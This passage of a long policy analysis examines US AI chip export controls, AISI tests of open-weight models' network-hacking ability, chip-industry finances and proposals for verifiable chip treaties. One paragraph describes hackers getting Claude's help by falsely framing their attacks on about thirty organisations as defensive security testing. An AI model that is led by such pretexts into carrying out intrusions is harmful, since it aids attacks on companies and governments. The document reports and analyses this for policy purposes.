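**Taking over a network.** The simulated company network had about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. The testers gave each model access to one part of the network and let it process 100 million word fragments per attempt. On average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 of the 32 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone first gave it access.

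Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and contained a route to the target that its designers had deliberately included. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the estimates for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests about cyberattacks, which leaves fewer answers to learn from than for ordinary programming. If so, the safeguards on closed models also limit how much hacking ability a competitor can copy.

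Open-weight models had nevertheless been catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

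### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stage of training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the most dangerous hacking abilities.

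Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81% and the original Kimi K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, solved 85.7%. A model that is good at finding mistakes in code can use the same skill to attack it, so a developer probably can't remove hacking ability completely without making the model worse at programming.

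AISI tested the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better defences, including real-time antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is not meaningful with so few attempts. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

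In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models, including Mythos 5, from all foreigners. Five months later, anyone with enough chips could download and run a model that did about as well on these tests. That model refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Mythos 5 may still be better at other kinds of hacking, such as finding undiscovered flaws, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, which means both are improving quickly.

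Defenders can use that gap to fix flaws, but a published fix also shows attackers where to look. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish fixes to its code before users receive the update, so users can remain vulnerable in the meantime. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

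### Renting the attacker's tools

Attackers can sometimes use a closed model instead of an open-weight one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers presented their work to Claude as defensive security testing and used it to carry out an estimated 80–90% of the detailed work of attacking about thirty companies and government bodies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude's output included some exaggerated or invented findings, so the hackers had to check it.

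Chip controls were irrelevant to this operation because the hackers didn't need to own the servers Claude ran on. Export controls on model weights wouldn't have stopped it either. A ban on foreign users might have made it harder, but the hackers deceived Claude about the purpose of their work and could presumably have lied to Anthropic about their nationality too.

### Are the controls aimed at something else?

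Defenders of the controls can accept most of this evidence. They argue that the controls were meant to limit the quality and number of the most advanced AI systems a rival can run, not to keep every drone from recognising a tank. The distribution of computing power fits this aim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

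A lead of that size could matter a great deal in some military work. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A country that can run many more copies of such a model can search more software and may find a flaw before its rival does. It can also test more ideas for the next model.

China has plenty of computing power, however, for attacks of the kind AISI tested. At $42 each, 10,000 successful attacks would cost $420,000. One per cent of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 28,000 chips, enough to hold about 1,500 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 if each chip had an H100's memory. An attacker would probably run short of suitable targets, or of people to use the stolen information, before running short of chips.

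The controls might have achieved more if officials had enforced them better. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If Moonshot did use them, its Kimi K3 model is partly a product of smuggling or illegal use, and the model's success is evidence that developers of leading models still want the chips the controls cover. The accusation doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without those chips.

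The evidence supports the defenders' claim about scale better than it supports BIS's original claim about weapons. The United States has far more computing power and, at least for now, the best models. But the controls have not kept image recognition out of Russian drones, and the Chinese military can run capable models that Chinese companies give away. Nobody has shown publicly that either country gave up a military project for lack of AI chips, though a government would be unlikely to announce such a decision.

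In hacking, the American lead is several months, and much of the benefit depends on routine security work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which organisations can fix without access to a leading model.

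## Who gains and who loses money from the controls?

The controls' effect on company finances is easier to measure than their effect on armies. It also helps explain the rules, because companies that stand to gain or lose billions of dollars have lobbied over which products the rules cover and who may buy them.

### What Nvidia and AMD have lost

Nvidia's accounts show that its Chinese revenue fell in the year of the first chip controls and then grew quickly.

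| Financial year ending | Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of its total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia kept its Chinese business growing by selling chips designed to fall just under the limits. China's share of its revenue still fell, because American cloud companies were increasing their orders faster.

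The biggest single loss came in April 2025, when the government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China and could not easily sell elsewhere. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders it had placed with suppliers, and estimated that it would lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its chip for China, the MI308. China provided 24% of AMD's revenue in 2024, but much of that came from products the rules don't cover, such as processors for personal computers.

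Permission to sell the H200 has restored little of this business. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company, said that these shipments had stopped but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

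Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, so the licensed sales made up about 2%. If China had still accounted for 13% of revenue, as it did two years earlier, sales there would have been about $15 billion. But Nvidia probably lost much less than the difference, because its total revenue had doubled in a year and chips for China would have used memory and factory capacity that it needed for other customers. Losing sales in China would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere fell.

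### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia defends selling to China mainly on security grounds rather than for the revenue. It says sales keep Chinese developers tied to its CUDA software, which gives the United States some influence over Chinese AI, and take customers from Huawei. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, says restrictions could instead give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Caputo and Curi (2026) write in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that Huang has largely persuaded President Trump and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, of this.

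Opponents reply that a chip adds to China's computing power as soon as it is installed, whereas any benefit from dependence comes years later, if at all. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would add about a fifth to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates was available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

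The Reuters figure may be too high, or Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as revenue. At roughly $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Even small deliveries matter. Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, and that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days.

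At present, most Nvidia chips sold in China would not replace Huawei ones, because a memory shortage limits Huawei's production and customers want more chips than it can supply. This weakens the argument for keeping China dependent on Nvidia. Competition from Nvidia would probably force Huawei to lower its prices, leaving it less money for research, but Chinese developers would still have more chips in total.

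Huang's reasoning fits the years before 2022, when Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips despite large state subsidies for domestic ones. The Chinese government seems to accept his reasoning, since it has restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. But these restrictions make the strategy hard to carry out now. Beijing can let in enough Nvidia chips to relieve a shortage, perhaps for training leading models, and steer remaining demand to Huawei. China would then gain computing power without becoming much more dependent on American technology.

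### A licence with a price

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of H20 and MI308 chips to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The deal was legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The deal raised little money at first because Nvidia sold hardly any H20s to China in the following months.

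For the H200, the government raised its share to 25% and collected it as a tariff on imports. Under the 2026 arrangement, the chips enter the United States and incur the tariff there before going to China, although they could be shipped directly from Taiwan (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The laboratory tests in the January rule provide an official reason for this route.

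If customs officers valued the chips at their selling price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would raise $600 million. The federal government spends more than that in an hour, so the revenue is unlikely to be the main reason for the policy.

Critics object that charging for permission to export turns a security rule into a trade rule. Once the government accepts payment, companies and foreign governments can reasonably treat the rule as a trade barrier and negotiate over it. The United States also has a harder time asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales for shared security while it earns money from its own sales.

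Supporters say controlled sales give Washington bargaining power, because it can offer China more chips in return for concessions or threaten to stop selling them. The November rule on rented chips came out on the day Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says Trump often takes or threatens such action before these meetings.

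Such bargaining has had some success, including the 2025 deals in which China eased its controls on minerals. Offers to sell the H200 have been less useful. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China withheld its own approval for large-scale imports. Offering the chip gives the US little leverage if China isn't sure it wants its companies to buy it.

### Why toolmakers sold more to China after the controls

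The companies that make chipmaking machines have more at stake in China than Nvidia does. China's share of their revenue rose sharply after the United States introduced its controls, according to their accounts.

| Company | Country | Earlier share of revenue from China | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 14% (2022) | 36% (2024) |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | About a quarter (year to March 2023) | 44% (year to March 2024) |
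| Applied Materials | United States | 27% (year to October 2023) | 37% (year to October 2024) |
| Lam Research | United States | 26% (year to June 2023) | 42% (year to June 2024) |
| KLA | United States | 27% (year to June 2023) | 43% (year to June 2024) |

Part of the increase came from Chinese factories stockpiling machines before the next ban could take effect. ASML also delivered orders it had been too busy to fill earlier, and China was building many factories for older kinds of chip, which the rules mostly allow. A toolmaker can therefore earn more for a year or two because customers expect a ban, then lose the business when those customers have enough machines or the ban takes effect.

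Uneven rules can simply move orders from one country to another. The American restrictions of October 2022 took effect nine months before the Japanese ones and eleven months before the Dutch ones. A US House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment from five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It also found that non-American toolmakers had sold to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

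American toolmakers therefore have a strong interest in allied governments adopting the same restrictions, so that competitors such as Tokyo Electron lose the same Chinese customers. Dutch and Japanese companies have the opposite interest, at least until the US government threatens to apply its own rules to their machines.

A new restriction can cost a toolmaker a lot of money even if it adds no machines to the control list. Applied Materials expected the 2025 rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms to cut its revenue in the next financial year by $600 million. The rule has since been suspended.

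Chinese toolmakers gain no matter which foreign company loses the order. Naura's revenue grew by 35% in 2024, to about 30 billion yuan. Each new customer also gives its engineers another factory where they can find out what goes wrong with their machines.

### Winners and losers inside China

Chinese chip designers have gained customers and investors. Cambricon's revenue rose from 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.9 billion in the first half of 2025, and it went from a loss to a profit of about 1 billion yuan. When Moore Threads, a maker of graphics processors, went public in December 2025, it raised 8 billion yuan and its share price rose more than fivefold on the first day. Investors were betting on both the quality of its chips and Nvidia's absence from the Chinese market.

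Chinese AI developers pay much of the cost of the controls. When Huawei raises its prices, money moves from companies like ByteDance to Huawei, so China as a whole doesn't become poorer. But weaker chips require more electricity and programming time, which does make the country poorer.

Chinese chipmakers benefit when Beijing limits imports of H200s, while Chinese developers would like to buy more of them. So far Beijing has mostly sided with the chipmakers, although the deliveries of about 10,000 H200s suggest that it makes exceptions for large companies.

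### American AI developers and cloud companies

Some American AI developers want stricter controls than the government does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes. Such a ban would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers.

A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic has accepted some losses. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which an executive said would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the ban may also have helped Anthropic by shutting out companies that could have copied its models.

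The positions of the big cloud companies follow their interests more closely. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers, such as themselves, before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. A month later BIS put a similar protection for American customers into its rule on the H200. Microsoft also campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited its data centres abroad.

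### Data centres in South-East Asia and the Gulf

Data-centre operators in South-East Asia built part of their business on Chinese customers who could not import the best chips. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider was worth $80,000 per chip. An operator that loses a customer of this size still has to repay the money it borrowed for the hardware. It can probably find new customers while computing power is scarce, but perhaps on shorter contracts or at lower prices.

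The November rule also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local operators in the region. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence for advanced chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American cloud company in Malaysia can import them under the exemption for American firms. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press report (Tang, 2026), says that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must also identify their end users. Large American companies already have staff for this work, so compliance costs them less than it costs a small local operator.

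The Gulf states have less to lose, because they already needed licences and have agreed to limit their dealings with China. In November 2025 the United States authorised the Emirati AI company G42 and the Saudi AI company HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Gulf states might even gain if non-Chinese customers decide that data centres in Malaysia have become too risky.

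### Lobbying and the dispute inside the administration

Nvidia spent only about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, when it sold China more than $17 billion worth of products. It spent several million dollars on lobbying in 2025. Huang's personal access to the president probably mattered more than this spending. AsiaOne reports that he lobbied for months before the decision to ease the H200 rules.

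This access became a liability in 2026. Huang resigned in mid-November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for chip smuggling. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and its compliance teams now report directly to that committee, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, saying that information from the US government had made it confident that he was not a security risk. Huang later testified to Congress for 11 hours and admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said that the company had not known, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino,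 2026).

Trump also has a financial interest in Nvidia. His disclosures suggest that he held between $13 million and $62 million of its shares at the end of August 2026, up from about $1 million at the end of 2024 (The Straits Times, *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m*, 2026). The Trump Organization says the arrangements for his trades were meant to "avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*, 2026). No public evidence shows that the shares influenced his decisions, and he reportedly approved tougher action against smuggling more than once.

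Caputo and Curi base their account of that dispute on six unnamed senior sources. They report that Trump approved measures against companies suspected of diverting chips in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick and Kessler held them up each time. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the officials who wanted to act, with support from Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent's group. Musk wasn't a neutral adviser either, because his company SpaceX buys Nvidia chips in large numbers and competes with Chinese AI developers.

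A Commerce Department spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and the sources may have wanted to damage him. But other evidence supports their account. Former Commerce officials told CBS News that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule that came eleven days after the November meeting.

A Republican senator has since demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed. Other senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which would weaken the commerce secretary's control over the licences.

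## Could component controls become an agreement that both sides accept?

Policymakers in Washington disagree about how many chips the United States should let China have. Whatever they choose, the United States will set the limit alone and China will adapt to it. An arms control agreement would need China's consent, and China would want limits on the United States as well. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying, and a benefit that made the limits worth accepting.

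Some recent chip sales include part of such an agreement. The United Arab Emirates accepted export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Chinese companies that buy the H200 have to agree to screen their remote users, but the Chinese government has made no commitments of its own.

### What the nuclear treaty offers in return

The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody is diverting nuclear material from civilian plants. In return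 they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

AI chips fit this bargain badly, partly because their use is hard to inspect. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, so inspectors can tell the two apart with instruments. An H100 looks the same whether it is training a medical model or a military one. The IAEA also has a stable estimate of how much uranium-235 a state needs for a bomb, about 25 kilograms. Nobody has a comparable figure for the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI model, and better algorithms would keep lowering it.

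The treaty's two classes of member are another problem. China belongs to the privileged class for nuclear weapons and would be very unlikely to accept the lower one for AI. A deal between Washington and Beijing would have to be more like New START, under which the United States and Russia accepted the same caps and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

The treaty's history is more encouraging. In 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it because neither wanted more states to have the bomb. Rivals who won't accept mutual limits may still agree to keep a capability from third parties, such as criminals who want AI for hacking.

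### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to chips. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the result a Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import the most advanced chips only if a new International AI Agency certified that the state regulated its leading AI developers.

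Under the domestic rules that Belfield has in mind, AI companies would have to:

- notify the government before a very large training run and, later on, assess its risks;
- protect their model weights from theft;
- report how they use their largest data centres, and eventually admit auditors;
- let outside experts test powerful models before release.

Members would receive advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy. Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages, starting with a register of chips and later adding audits and hardware features. Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take decades.

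Belfield argues that chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Belfield wanted to build on a Biden administration order that made American companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Without it, the United States might struggle to qualify for an agreement designed around its own chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the plan's five stages. China would have little reason to help enforce a system whose main project excluded it until the end.

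### From serial numbers to meters on the chip

The simplest check is a **registry** that gives every advanced chip a unique number and requires its owner to report each sale or move. Auditors pick numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them. An auditor who checks 100 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has sold only 100, the chance is about 63%. A registry would have given investigators the serial numbers of the uncatalogued processors in the Megaspeed case, but it would not include chips that China makes for itself or has already smuggled in.

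In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within five milliseconds of sending the number, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. The check also fails if somebody extracts the key and copies it to another machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

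**Inspection.** At a data centre, inspectors can compare the chips with the registry, look for tampering and check the company's usage reports against its electricity bills. They also need to find undeclared centres, which has become easier as clusters have grown. Training the language model BLOOM in 2022 used an average of about 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips needs about a thousand times as much, and infrared cameras can detect the heat.

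None of these checks shows what a chip is calculating. Belfield describes one scheme in which auditors send puzzles to chips at random. If a chip that is supposed to be idle fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn nothing else about the work, which protects the company's secrets.

A more ambitious idea is to meter how much computing a chip does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a chip with an allowance of operations that it uses up as it works. The allowance depends on a licence, and tiny security circuits spread across the chip verify that licence. Ten thousand such circuits, at fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would take up about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design uses a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The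 sealed case is easier to protect, but a successful attack on that one processor would defeat the whole system, and nobody has published how much this design would slow the AI chip down.

### Which checks work today?

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms of this kind and rated how close each is to use. The table gives the ratings for those that monitor computing.

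| Mechanism | What it reveals | Ansari's rating | Does it need new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now | No |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it tries to hide | No |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting | Near-term | No |
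| Power monitoring | Large clusters | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for telling AI from other work | No |
| Meters on the chip | How much the chip has calculated | Needs research and development | Yes, if the meter has to resist tampering |

The software for recognising AI training was right 95% of the time in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. This gap matters more for a treaty than for domestic regulation, since a government that wanted to cheat could order its companies to help.

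The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari thinks they would be enough for cooperative domestic companies, but that a treaty would need something like the sealed processor. As with the IAEA's inspections, it would be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector could find, even if the hardware could be broken into.

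Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters, and another four years would pass before enough chips with meters were in use. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Old chips would still work without meters, but they would make up a shrinking share of the total if production kept growing as fast as it has.

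### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, which might be long enough to add software to existing chips but not to design new ones. The bill was still before Congress in late April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

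The bill would make denial more effective without bringing the two countries closer to an agreement, because China would have no say in the checks. It might make an agreement harder. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia said its chips had no hidden means of access or control. If the Chinese government suspects that location software is an American spying tool, it is unlikely to trust an American meter that can shut down a chip. For both sides to accept such a meter, both governments would probably have to inspect its design, and a neutral agency might have to issue the licences.

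### Would either side sign?

A state under embargo has little reason to let inspectors in. They would learn where its largest data centres are and might find smuggled chips, and the embargo could continue anyway. Belfield proposes offering chips in return for accepting inspection. That worked with the Gulf states, which had no chip industry to protect. The offer might not work with China, which has ordered few H200s, although China might want newer chips more.

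A better reason for China to sign could be that inspections would also apply to the United States. The United States has far more computing power, so a cap on the largest clusters would restrict American companies more than Chinese ones. This may also make the United States harder to persuade than China. It would have to give up less under an agreement limited to preventing theft and criminal misuse.

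An independent Chinese chip supply would weaken the offer further. Huawei's output is still much smaller than Nvidia's, so access to American chips is valuable to China. But chip meters would not be widespread until the 2030s, and China may need American chips much less by then. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is about as long as it would take to develop and deploy the hardware.

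Losing this leverage wouldn't rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons even though the Soviet Union didn't depend on the United States for them. China would then have to register and meter chips from its own factories, and it would do that only if it wanted the agreement for reasons other than imports.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs to hide. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every nine months, as it has before, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 60 in five and a half years and only six in eight years. By the time meters were common, they could do little to stop anyone from training a model as capable as today's. Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would make the proposal "much less motivating".

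Belfield would reply that the agreement is for the most advanced models. Leading developers use better algorithms too, and they still want as many chips as they can get, so Belfield expects the threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time. But Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that even a fixed threshold can miss leading models. An agreement on chips could delay the spread of a new capability, but governments would need other defences once that capability became cheap.

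Chatham House recommends combining limits on training compute, limits on who can ask a model which questions, and identity checks for cloud customers. Evading all of these controls would be harder than evading one. But they would work only if countries coordinated them and the American and Chinese governments kept supporting them, since American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure.

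### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two governments' talks in 2026 were much more modest than any of these proposals. They held their first dialogue on AI that September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although China had consistently wanted to reopen them (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

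Later that month, Trump and Xi set up a regular "super intelligence" dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. It was not clear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

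Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more ambitious. Before the leaders met again in November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the United States announced its rule on rented chips. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The meeting went ahead, and Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"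 for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the chip controls, it also binds both countries equally. But Bessent mentioned no inspections, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

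The leaders announced no breakthrough on chips. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders". China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. It also quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

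If Garcia Herrero is right, Washington has something to offer in return for limits on AI. So far it has used export controls mainly to bargain over trade and minerals. The controls have strained the AI talks but not stopped them. The United States has also kept chips off the agenda, which rules out the central exchange in Belfield's proposal.

China may soon have more to bargain with, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
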